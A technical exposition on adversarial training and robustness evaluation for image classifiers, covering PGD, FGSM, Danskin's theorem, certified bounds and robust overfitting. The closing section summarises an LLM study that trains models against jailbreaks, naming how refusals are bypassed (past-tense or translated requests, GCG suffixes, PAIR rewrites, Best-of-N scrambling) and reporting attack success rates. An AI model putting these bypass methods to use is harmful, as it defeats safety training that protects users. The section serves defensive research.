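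PGD usually starts from a random point in the perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, with ε = 0.3, and 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255. In both cases, the steps add up to less than the full width of the set. On MNIST a coordinate can move at most 0.4, but the range from −0.3 to 0.3 is 0.6 wide, so a third of the random starting values are too far from a given end to reach it. On CIFAR-10 the proportion is one eighth.

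Each PGD step requires one gradient computation, which is about as much work as an ordinary training step. Adversarial training with T steps therefore takes about T + 1 times as much computation as normal training, which is 8 times for the CIFAR-10 setting and 41 times for the MNIST setting. Running the attack from r starting points raises this to about rT + 1 times. Mądry and colleagues used only one start per example during training, since each example gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

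### When one step is enough

The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, now known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε from the clean input:

δ = ε·sign(u)

It adds only one gradient computation per batch. For two classes, a linear score w·x and a loss φ(m) that strictly decreases with the margin, it is also exact. The input gradient is then φ′(m)·y·w, and since φ′(m) is negative, FGSM returns −ε·y·sign(w), the worst change derived earlier for linear scores. The min-max problem becomes an ordinary minimisation:

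min_w (1/n) Σᵢ φ(yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁)

If φ is also convex, this objective is convex too, and gradient methods can approach its global minimum. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) notes that such closed-form solutions exist for some convex losses but generally not for non-convex ones.

With three classes, FGSM can miss the worst perturbation even for a linear classifier. Suppose the earlier classifier, with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (−1, −1), receives the input (0.5, −0.2) with true class 1, and ε = 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm. The gradient of the cross-entropy at this input is (−0.72, 0.02), so FGSM moves the input to (0.2, 0.1), where the prediction is still correct and the cross-entropy is 0.92. The worst perturbation, (−0.3, −0.3), moves the input to (0.2, −0.5), where the classifier predicts class 3 and the cross-entropy is 0.96.

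PGD from the clean input also ends at (0.2, 0.1), no matter how many steps it takes, because that corner is a local maximum. With enough steps from a uniformly random start, it reaches the error with probability 5/12, or about 42%. Five independent starts raise this to 93%. Attacking each wrong class separately, as BETA does, always finds the error here.

### Local maxima in deep networks

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues investigated how much local maxima of the loss matter in deep networks. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, but their final losses were very similar. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only input gradients would find much higher losses, and therefore that a network able to withstand PGD would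 withstand all such attacks.

Similar losses are weaker evidence than they may seem. In the linear example, the two local maxima have cross-entropies of 0.92 and 0.96, but the classifier makes an error only at the higher one. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist. The conjecture also doesn't cover attacks that work without gradients, which later showed that many of the MNIST networks trained by Maini and colleagues were vulnerable.

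The same 2017 experiments compared training methods and network sizes on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The wide network's layers are ten times as wide as the simple network's.

| Network | Trained on | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
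| Wide | Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, widening the network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points but accuracy under attack by only 2.1. Capacity mattered more for small networks. On MNIST, some small networks that could learn to classify clean digits predicted the same class for every input when trained against PGD. Mądry and colleagues concluded that robust classification needs a larger network because the boundary between classes has to go around each example's whole perturbation set instead of a single point.

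### Catastrophic overfitting

The FGSM-trained networks in the table resist FGSM almost perfectly but do not resist PGD at all. This loss of robustness to PGD can happen late in training. Cevher reproduces results from Robey and colleagues for a network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Under ten-step PGD, its best checkpoint classified 42.6% of test images correctly, but its last checkpoint managed only 1.5%. Accuracy under FGSM was 94% at both checkpoints.

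Wong, Rice and Kolter named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). They showed that FGSM with a random start and a step of 1.25ε could train a CIFAR-10 network to about 45% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255, which is close to the result of PGD training but takes much less computation. Training had to stop before the collapse, so they regularly ran PGD on a few training examples to detect it. In robust overfitting, by contrast, the network stays robust to strong attacks on the training data and loses robustness only on test data.

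FGSM tests only one point, at the far end of the step, so training can lower the loss there and leave it high in between. Suppose that the margin along the FGSM direction, at a fraction s of the full step, is

m(s) = 1 − 12s(1 − s)

At s = 0 the margin is falling, so FGSM steps in this direction. At s = 1 the margin is back at 1, so the classifier is correct at the point FGSM reaches and the training loss there is low. At s = 1/2 the margin is −2, and any attack that takes smaller steps finds the error.

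Later in 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion supported this explanation with measurements in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They compared the input gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point in its perturbation set. The two gradients pointed in similar directions before the collapse but became much less similar during it, so a linear approximation no longer described the loss. A random start did not prevent the collapse at larger ε. Adding a penalty to keep the gradients aligned prevented it but required more computation.

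### Danskin's theorem

PGD training avoids most of these problems, but step 3 of the loop still needs a justification. For a single training example x, let g(θ, δ) be the loss at x + δ, and let G(θ) be its maximum over δ in Δ. Gradient descent on G requires the gradient of G, but the loop computes the gradient of g at one particular δ.

Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, relates the two. It requires Δ to be closed and bounded, g to be continuous and differentiable in θ for every δ, and the gradient ∇_θ g(θ, δ) to be continuous in θ and δ together. Let Δ*(θ) be the set of all maximisers at θ. Then the rate at which G changes as θ moves in a direction h is

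G′(θ; h) = max_{δ∈Δ*(θ)} h·∇_θ g(θ, δ)

If there is only one maximiser δ*, G is differentiable at θ with gradient ∇_θ g(θ, δ*), so the training loop computes the correct gradient when it holds δ* fixed.

Mądry and colleagues stated a stronger corollary, that if δ is any maximiser and v = ∇_θ g(θ, δ) is not zero, then a small enough step in the direction −v lowers G. Their proof sets h = v in Danskin's formula and obtains a rate of at least ‖v‖², which is positive. This proves that G rises in the direction v, but not that it falls in the direction −v, because G can have a kink at θ and rise on both sides. For G to fall in the direction −v, every maximiser's gradient must have a positive inner product with v.

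A simple counterexample is g(θ, δ) = θδ with δ in [−1, 1]. The maximum over δ is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser, including δ = 1, where the gradient of g with respect to θ is 1. A step of size η against this gradient moves θ to −η and raises the maximum from 0 to η.

One might object that 0 is already the minimum of |θ|, so no step could have helped. With two parameters, the gradient at a maximiser can point the wrong way even though a better direction exists. Let

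g(θ, δ) = 2θ₁δ + θ₂, with δ in [−1, 1]

so that G(θ) = 2|θ₁| + θ₂. At θ = (0, 0) every δ is again a maximiser. For δ = 1 the gradient is (2, 1), and a step of −η(2, 1) raises G from 0 to 3η, however small η is. A step of −η(0, 1) would have lowered it to −η.

### A remedy and how much it helps

In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) pointed out the error and proposed a correction called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). DDi computes several maximisers for each example, finds the shortest weighted average of their gradients, and steps in the opposite direction. In the two-parameter example, δ = 1 and δ = −1 have the gradients (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Their shortest weighted average is (0, 1), so DDi steps in the direction (0, −1), which lowers G.

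The method works because v, the shortest average of the gradients, has an inner product of at least ‖v‖² with each of them. A small step against v therefore lowers the loss at each of these maximisers. Because DDi selects only finitely many maximisers, it can still miss one whose gradient points in a different direction.

Latorre and colleagues tested DDi on a synthetic problem and on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training than with PGD, and training was more stable. These gains came in a setting that meets the theorem's conditions. In *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, Cevher, one of the five authors, also shows results after adding back the ReLU units, momentum and batch normalisation (rescaling each layer's values over the batch) that practical networks use. For networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, PGD still performed better than DDi, and Latorre and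 colleagues say current theory cannot explain this. Cevher remarks in *Mathematics of Data* that the lack of a descent direction does not seem to matter in practice.

Wherever G is differentiable, every maximiser δ gives the same gradient, because G − g(·, δ) is never negative and equals zero at θ, so its gradient there must be zero. Under Danskin's conditions, G is differentiable at almost every θ, so the gradient from an exact maximiser can be misleading only at exceptional points. Near such a point, a step can still be too long. With G = |θ|, a step of 0.1 from θ = 0.01 leads to −0.09 and raises the loss, though a smaller step would have lowered it. Cevher's slides show that perturbations found from different starting points are far apart but have similar losses, so near-ties between maximisers are probably common.

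A more practical concern is that PGD may not find a true maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem that covers ReLU networks but requires at least one optimal δ. With a suboptimal δ, the gradient can be zero, and training stalls. With the hinge loss, this happens if the attack stops where the margin is above 1 while another perturbation in Δ causes an error. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region around it, so the training step still lowers the loss against an adversary confined to that region. This argument does not cover the rest of Δ, but it fits the steady fall in adversarial training loss that they observed.

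Gains from DDi on text classifiers were mostly spurious. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative and attacked it by replacing words. The model's accuracy under attack was 20.4% with ordinary training and 61.1% with DDi. The difference came mainly from a step in DDi that rescales every gradient to length 1. Ordinary training with the same rescaling reached 53.0%. Both rescaled models gave their predicted class a probability of almost 100% on nearly every input, which made it hard for the attack to identify the replacement words that brought it closer to an error.

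Raina and colleagues then divided the scores by a constant, called the temperature, fitted on clean validation data. This calibration changes no prediction but makes the probabilities less extreme. Attacks computed on the rescaled scores reduced the accuracy of the original models to 23.1% for DDi and 21.4% for ordinary training with gradient rescaling. When they used seven PGD steps instead of three to find each perturbation in DDi training, accuracy after calibration rose to 31.2%, so a more thorough inner search seemed to help.

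### What convergence proofs assume

No theorem guarantees that the loop solves the min-max problem for the networks people train. Cevher quotes work showing that, for general min-max problems that are neither convex for the learner nor concave for the adversary, finding even an approximate local solution is PPAD-complete, so an efficient algorithm probably does not exist. Simple methods can also move away from the solution. For example, if one player adjusts θ to lower θδ while the other adjusts δ to raise it, using simultaneous gradient steps of size η, each step multiplies their distance from the solution at (0, 0) by √(1 + η²). Adversarial training differs because it searches for a new δ at every θ instead of adjusting both a little at a time.

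In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019), Gao, Cai and colleagues studied very wide networks. Training moves the parameters of such a network so little from their random starting values that the scores are almost linear in θ, which makes the learner's problem nearly convex. They proved that the training loss against the chosen attack comes close to the lowest worst-case loss available near the starting point. The attack need not be optimal, but the guarantee covers only the losses that this attack finds. Their proof that the lowest worst-case loss is itself small requires an unusual activation function and a width that grows exponentially with the input dimension d.

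In 2020, Yi Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues removed both requirements for two-layer ReLU networks. Their result requires only polynomial width, provided that the training inputs are far enough apart. Both results concern the training loss and do not bound the robust generalisation gap.

Other work analyses the attack itself. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) finds that scaling inputs down makes adversarial training converge faster in its initial phase. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora prove convergence for two-layer networks of any width and from any initialisation, but assume that a linear classifier can separate the data.

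Mianjy and Arora also change the loss that the adversary maximises. They reflect the surrogate φ(m) about the origin to get −φ(−m), a lower bound on the 0-1 loss. For two-class cross-entropy this gives −log(1 + e^m). Both losses fall as the margin rises, so the same δ maximises both, but their slopes differ. At a margin of 5, the slope of cross-entropy is −0.007 and that of the reflected loss is −0.993. An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient therefore keeps moving even when the network is confident and correct. PGD with the sign of the gradient benefits less, because the gradient's size doesn't affect its steps unless the gradient is rounded to zero.

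### Minimising a certified upper bound

With PGD as the attack, adversarial training minimises a lower bound on R̂_S(θ). Certified training instead minimises an upper bound, which it gets by computing a value that the loss cannot exceed for any δ in Δ.

The simplest way to obtain an upper bound on the inner maximum is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of each input coordinate and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's value. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix W, it multiplies the midpoints of the input ranges by W and their half-widths by the absolute values of W's entries. This takes about as much computation as passing two inputs through the network, far less than a PGD attack with many steps.

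The interval bounds can be loose because the method bounds each unit separately, even though the units depend on the same input. For example, suppose a network has a single input x = 0.5 with ε = 0.1, two hidden units h₁ = ReLU(2x) and h₂ = ReLU(x), and a margin of h₁ − h₂ − 0.3. As x goes from 0.4 to 0.6, h₁ ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and h₂ from 0.4 to 0.6. The interval method combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ and obtains a lower bound of −0.1 on the margin, but no single x gives both values. The true margin is x − 0.3, which is never below 0.1 in this range, so the example is robustly correct but the interval method cannot prove it.

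With two classes, the true worst-case cross-entropy in this example is log(1 + e^(−0.1)) = 0.64, and the interval bound is log(1 + e^(0.1)) = 0.74. Certified training would lower the bound. Once the bound is below log 2 = 0.69, the example is provably safe from every allowed change. With more classes, we bound each score difference f_θ(x + δ)_y − f_θ(x + δ)_k from below and substitute these bounds into the cross-entropy formula.

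Convex relaxations give tighter bounds by enclosing each ReLU unit's possible input-output pairs in a convex region, often a polygon. They track how units depend on shared inputs, and in the example they give the exact answer because both units stay on throughout. However, they need more computation and memory, and in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022), Jovanović and colleagues found that interval bounds often gave higher certified accuracy than tighter relaxations, whose bounds can change abruptly with θ and are therefore harder to minimise.

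Recent methods mix an attack with interval bounds during training, then use a slower, more precise verifier to certify the finished network. In 2024, De Palma and colleagues reported that this approach reached about 63% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, with 80% accuracy on clean images. At ε = 8/255, these figures fell to about 35% and 53%. *CTBench*, published in 2025 by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, retested the main methods under equal conditions and found that newer methods lost much of their apparent advantage once older ones were comparably tuned.

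*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reported a much higher figure for adversarial training, about 74% under AutoAttack at 8/255, with a larger network and far more training data. The 74% is an upper bound on that network's robust accuracy and the 35% is a lower bound, so part of the difference may be robustness that nobody can prove. But the certified network classifies only 53% of clean images correctly, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed 53%. At this ε, the guarantee still comes with a large loss of ordinary accuracy.

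### Signs of a badly solved inner problem

An attack that has found the maximum cannot improve with more effort. If the adversarial loss keeps rising when one adds steps or restarts, the earlier value was too low. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network shows this on test images:

| Accuracy under PGD | One start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The measured error rises from 6.8% to 10.7%. For the wide CIFAR-10 network, increasing the number of PGD steps from 7 to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. The attack can still fail after the loss stops rising. In the linear example, PGD started from the clean input stays at the wrong corner however many steps it takes, but random restarts or a different attack would reveal the error.

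Higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones is an even clearer warning, because an exact adversary can never help the classifier. The wide FGSM-trained network in the table above correctly classified 90.3% of clean images and 95.1% of attacked ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change to the image, and the network had learned to predict the label from that change, an effect known as label leaking.

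Another test is to compare direct attacks with transferred ones, which use another network's gradients. The direct attack has more information, so it should do at least as much harm. On the same FGSM-trained network, however, FGSM images made with a normally trained wide network reduced accuracy to 53.7%, so the network's own gradients were a poor guide to its errors. Raina and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often after they divided the scores by a temperature. Such an increase also means that the original attack was too weak.

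A final check is to test with a very large ε. If the adversary can change every pixel by 0.5, it can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can do better than always guessing the most common class. Mądry and colleagues point out that *Understanding Adversarial Training* nevertheless reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, measured only with FGSM.

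## Measuring the gap on held-out data

### The procedure

Once training ends, anyone can attack the training examples and estimate R̂_S(θ̂). Estimating the population risk R(θ̂) takes examples from D that had no influence on θ̂, which is the purpose of a test set. *S2O* follows the usual practice of estimating one risk from training samples and the other from test samples. The steps are:

1. Freeze θ̂. Switch off random cropping and other augmentation, and make batch normalisation use fixed statistics, so that the same input always gets the same scores.
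2. Fix one loss, one perturbation set and one attack, including its number of steps, step size and restarts.
3. Run this attack on the training examples and on the test examples, and average the loss over each set.
4. Subtract the training average from the test average.

With the 0-1 loss and m test examples, a test error of p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so near p = 0.5 the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about one point either way. The training error has no sampling error if the attack covers all 50,000 training images, because R̂_S is defined on exactly those images. Attacking a random 10,000 of them instead saves time and, if the training error is 4%, raises the standard error of the gap only from 0.50 to 0.53 points.

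Yin and colleagues cite 96% training accuracy and 47% test accuracy, a gap of 49 points, give or take one. By comparison, the ordinary network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on the true labels had a clean gap of 14 points.

These intervals apply to one trained network, and training again with a different random seed gives a different θ̂. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports three runs of ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10, with a mean accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% and a standard deviation of 0.54 points. The seed therefore matters about as much as the choice of test images, and a claim that one training method beats another by half a point needs several runs of each.

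### Four common mistakes

Training code usually prints an average loss for each epoch, meaning one pass through the training data. Because θ changes after every batch, even the last of these values averages over hundreds of different classifiers, most of them worse than the final one, so it tends to overestimate R̂_S(θ̂). For example, if the adversarial training error falls steadily from 30% to 20% during the last epoch, the logged average is 25%. With a test error of 50%, the gap then appears to be 25 percentage points when it is really 30.

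Another mistake is to subtract a training cross-entropy from a test error. Even when both terms are cross-entropies, their difference can be far from the gap in error. For example, suppose there are two classes, every training example has a robust margin of 2, and half the test examples have a robust margin of 2 and the other half −1. The gap is then 0.5 in error and 0.59 in worst-case cross-entropy. Doubling all scores leaves the error gap at 0.5 but raises the cross-entropy gap to 1.05.

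People also attack the two sets with different strengths, often taking the training figure from the quick attack used in training and the test figure from a stronger one. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 trained networks. One of them, trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, is 74.5% accurate on training images and 49.5% accurate on test images under 20-step PGD, a gap of 25.0 points. AutoAttack lowers its test accuracy to 46.3%. Subtracting this from the PGD training accuracy would give a gap of about 28 points, but the extra three points would only reflect the change of attack.

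Finally, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest test error makes that error an underestimate, because the choice favours checkpoints that happen to do well on the test images. If 100 checkpoints had the same true error and independent test results, the lowest test error would be about 2.5 standard errors below the true error, or 1.25 points on CIFAR-10. Checkpoints from one training run tend to fail on the same images, so the bias is normally smaller. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate validation set avoids the bias, provided that the test set stays unused until the choice is final.

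### An attack misses some errors

Even when measured carefully, the error under attack is only a lower bound on the adversarial error, because the attack may not find the change that maximises the loss. *S2O* distinguishes in its notation between the change an attack returns and the one that maximises the loss, and uses only the second to define R(θ).

The difference between two lower bounds is not a bound of either kind. Let a_S be the fraction of training examples on which Δ contains an error that the attack misses, and a_T the same fraction for test examples. Then

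measured gap = gap under an exact adversary + a_S − a_T

Suppose the exact adversarial errors are 30% on training examples and 55% on test examples.

| Missed on training | Missed on test | Measured training error | Measured test error | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| 10% | 2% | 20% | 53% | 33 points |
| 2% | 10% | 28% | 45% | 17 points |

The measured gap is too large when the attack misses more errors on training examples than on test examples. This can happen if the network has become so confident on the training examples that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. The measured gap is too small when the attack misses more errors on test examples, which is likely because there are more errors there to miss. For example, if the true error rates are 30% on training examples and 55% on test examples, an attack that misses one error in ten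 on both sets would measure 27% and 49.5%, a gap of 22.5 points instead of 25.

In PRBench, one network trained mainly on the most harmful of several random changes to each image kept an accuracy of 33.45% under 20-step PGD, with a gap of only 1.13 points. But the C&W (Carlini and Wagner) attack, which lowers the margin directly, reduced its accuracy to zero.

### AutoAttack and certificates

Combining different attacks reduces the number of missed errors. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, runs four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other targets particular wrong classes using a ratio of score differences as its loss, so multiplying all scores by a constant has no effect. The third attack searches for the smallest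 change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches of the image. Because it uses no gradients, it can find errors that gradient-based attacks miss when the gradients are misleading.

Users don't have to tune AutoAttack for each network, which makes results easier to compare. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. The paper also reports results against its own combination of FGSM, two versions of PGD and C&W. As with AutoAttack, the classifier fails on an example if any one of the attacks succeeds.

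Accuracy under AutoAttack is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, modifies a trained network to remove small deviations of its internal values from their mean. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, this raised the leading network's AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack, designed for this particular defence, then reduced the figure to 73.10%. It ran APGD but replaced the added operation with a smoother one when computing gradients. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench reports a rise from 42.67% to 44.78% under AutoAttack and a fall to 42.25% under the adaptive attack. In both cases the modified network ended up slightly below the original, so the apparent gain came from a weakness in AutoAttack. The maintainers of RobustBench therefore invite adaptive attacks and treat the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved as the relevant figure.

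Certificates approach the adversarial error from above. Write A for the attacked error and C for the certified error, which is the fraction of examples that a verifier cannot prove robustly correct. The exact adversarial error lies between A and C on each set, and so

A_T − C_S ≤ R̂_T(θ̂) − R̂_S(θ̂) ≤ C_T − A_S

where R̂_T is the average adversarial loss on the test set. For example, if A_S = 30%, C_S = 40%, A_T = 45% and C_T = 60%, the gap between the two samples is at least 5 and at most 30 points. The attacks alone would suggest 15. The uncertainty of about one point from the finite test set comes on top.

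This range is useful only if the verifier can prove that most robust examples are robust, which usually requires certified training. For a large network trained with PGD, C can be close to 100% on both sets, and the inequality then allows almost any gap. A certificate for the training set alone does not guarantee robustness on fresh data. Yin and colleagues point out that work on provable defences has usually concentrated on the training error without guaranteeing generalisation.

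### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, people often train for as long as they can, because the test error usually keeps falling or at least doesn't rise. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that in adversarial training this can substantially increase the robust test error. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 and tested the network with ten-step PGD throughout training. They lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves θ, after 100 and 150 epochs. The robust test error reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first drop, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the robust training loss kept falling.

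The same happened on other data sets. All figures in the table are for ℓ∞ changes, and the final error is an average over the last five epochs.

| Data set | ε | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a network that others had published. The published version was far more robust than the fully trained one, so some of its robustness came from early stopping.

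Robust overfitting means that the test error rises as training continues, and a large gap does not imply it. A network can have a gap of 20 points while its test error is still falling. The distinction matters for the choice of network size. When Rice and colleagues widened their networks, both the lowest and the final test error eventually improved, but at every width the final network was clearly worse than the best checkpoint. Changing the learning rate more gradually made the error curves smoother, but the overfitting remained and the lowest test error was higher.

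Early stopping explained much of the progress attributed to newer training methods. The reported robust test error for TRADES was 43.4%, which many regarded as a substantial improvement over PGD training. Rice and colleagues measured 42.3% for the best checkpoint of a PGD-trained network, using the same architecture and attack. When they ran TRADES to the end of training, its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. The reported advantage had come from comparing an early TRADES checkpoint with the final PGD-trained network.

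All these best checkpoints were chosen on the test set. To check how much this understated their error, Rice and colleagues trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, with 1,000 training images set aside for validation. The checkpoint with the lowest validation error had a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest test error, a difference of 20 test images. A validation set of 1,000 images measures each error only to within about three points, but that was enough to detect a rise of several points.

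They also tried other remedies on the same kind of network, each with its best setting:

| Remedy | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation data | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (blanking out part of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (training on blends of two images) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
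| Extra images labelled by another classifier | 40.2% | 47.1% |

No remedy gave a lower final error than early stopping. Penalties strong enough to prevent overfitting also prevented the network from fitting the data well. The 500,000 extra images helped, but the test error then swung widely from one epoch to the next, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points at the end. The 40.2% is the lowest point of those swings and was again chosen on the test set, so part of the improvement may be luck. The BETA training of Robey and colleagues later nearly avoided robust overfitting, but it required much more computation.

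### Generated data and larger networks

More training images were the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping, and later work used far more of them. A diffusion model trained on the real images can generate as many new labelled ones as time allows. Carlini reproduces an older copy of the RobustBench table, in which two networks trained with 50 million generated images are near the top, at 70.69% and 71.07% on CIFAR-10. In April 2026 the highest accuracy against all known attacks was about three points higher, at 73.71%, from a larger network trained with 300 million.

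That network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which fitted curves to the robust accuracy of networks of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. The curves rise slowly and level off at around 90%, so scale alone would not bring the error close to zero. Progress on the ranking has also slowed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the ranking's CIFAR-10 list had 98 models, none newer than 2024, with an average accuracy of 53.44% under AutoAttack.

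On ImageNet, where the perturbation limit is 4/255, 30 models averaged 46.69% robust accuracy. The record was 59.56% before MeanSparse claimed 59.64% in mid-2024, but that figure comes from AutoAttack and is open to the same doubt as MeanSparse's CIFAR results. The most robust models are also less accurate on clean images. The ten most robust on CIFAR-10 classify an average of 93.65% of clean images correctly, almost six points below the best ordinary classifier Bunzel found.

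None of these figures gives a generalisation gap, because RobustBench lists only test accuracy. Generated data also makes the gap harder to define. Let G be the distribution of the generated images and R_G the adversarial risk under G. If all training images come from G, the test error on real images exceeds the training error by about

[R(θ̂) − R_G(θ̂)] + [R_G(θ̂) − R̂_S(θ̂)]

Training on more generated images reduces the second bracket, which is an ordinary generalisation gap under G. It does not remove the first bracket, which measures the mismatch between G and the real distribution D. With the 0-1 loss, the first bracket is at most the total variation distance between G and D, which is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. One can estimate the two brackets separately by attacking a batch of generated images that training did not use.

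### The gap under different training methods

PRBench reports the generalisation gap as training accuracy minus test accuracy under the same attack. The table shows its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where training accuracy is the sum of the reported test accuracy and gap. ALP and CLP both penalise differences between the probabilities for clean and altered inputs, but ALP computes the cross-entropy on the altered input and CLP on the clean one. KL-PGD chooses perturbations as TRADES does, then trains on the altered inputs with cross-entropy.

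| Trained with | Clean, test | PGD-20, training | PGD-20, test | Gap | AutoAttack, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.85% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 74.5% | 49.46% | 25.02 | 46.34% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 69.3% | 53.15% | 16.12 | 48.99% |
| MART | 82.26% | 71.2% | 53.84% | 17.40 | 46.94% |
| CLP | 81.47% | 68.7% | 53.34% | 15.32 | 49.05% |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 63.0% | 48.43% | 14.57 | 44.77% |
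| ALP | 73.98% | 62.5% | 54.08% | 8.44 | 48.41% |

The ordinary network has a gap of zero because it misclassifies every attacked image in both the training and test sets. A small gap is therefore worth little unless the training error is also low. A regulariser can shrink the gap just by making the network fit the training data worse. ALP's gap is 16.6 points smaller than that of PGD training, but 12.0 of those points come from lower accuracy on training images and only 4.6 from higher accuracy on test images. KL-PGD reduces the gap by 10.5 points but is slightly less robust than PGD training on test images.

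The choice of attack also affects the comparison. ALP has the highest test accuracy under PGD, but CLP has the highest under AutoAttack. Test accuracy is lower under AutoAttack than under PGD by 6.9 points for MART and 3.1 for PGD training, so PGD misses more of MART's errors. Zhang and colleagues measured the gaps in this table only with PGD. If PGD missed no errors on MART's training images, MART's true gap would be at least 24.3 points, close to the 25.0 measured for PGD training. If PGD missed more errors on those images than on the test images, MART's true gap would be below the 17.4 measured with PGD. Running AutoAttack on the training images would narrow this range.

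### A language-model study of the same problem

Language models that have learned to refuse harmful requests can often still be made to comply, sometimes just by putting the request in the past tense or translating it. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to the difference between the empirical and the population robust risk. They argue that earlier methods focused mostly on the inner maximisation and neglected how poorly a small, fixed set of training prompts covers the ways people can phrase a harmful request.

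Their adversary does not edit the words of the prompt. It adds a change δ to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model. Let x be a prompt, y a harmful response and r a refusal. The adversary raises

log p_θ(y | x + δ) − log p_θ(r | x + δ)

and the learner lowers it, so that the refusal becomes more likely than the harmful response. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), obtains the prompts as follows:

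1. Take a harmful response from an existing data set.
2. Use a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write 1,000 prompts that could have led to this response.
3. Try these prompts on the model that is to be trained, and keep the 16 that produce the most harmful answers.
4. Train against embedding changes around the selected prompts, with an extra term that keeps the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to what it was.

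The 100 harmful behaviours in the training data yield 1,600 prompts. Hu and colleagues used five attacks to test the resulting models on 100 behaviours from a different collection, JailbreakBench. GCG uses gradients to optimise a suffix, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request. Best-of-N randomly scrambles the text up to 1,000 times, and direct sampling repeats the unaltered request 1,000 times. Inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model. The last two columns show the share of behaviours for which an attack succeeded. CAT applies the same embedding-based training to the original prompts, and MixAT-GCG adds prompts optimised by GCG.

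| Model | Training | Inpainting | Any of the five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Original model | 98% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B | CAT | 88% | 88% |
| Llama3-8B | MixAT-GCG | 77% | 77% |
| Llama3-8B | DAT | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original model | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT-GCG | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 14% | 18% |

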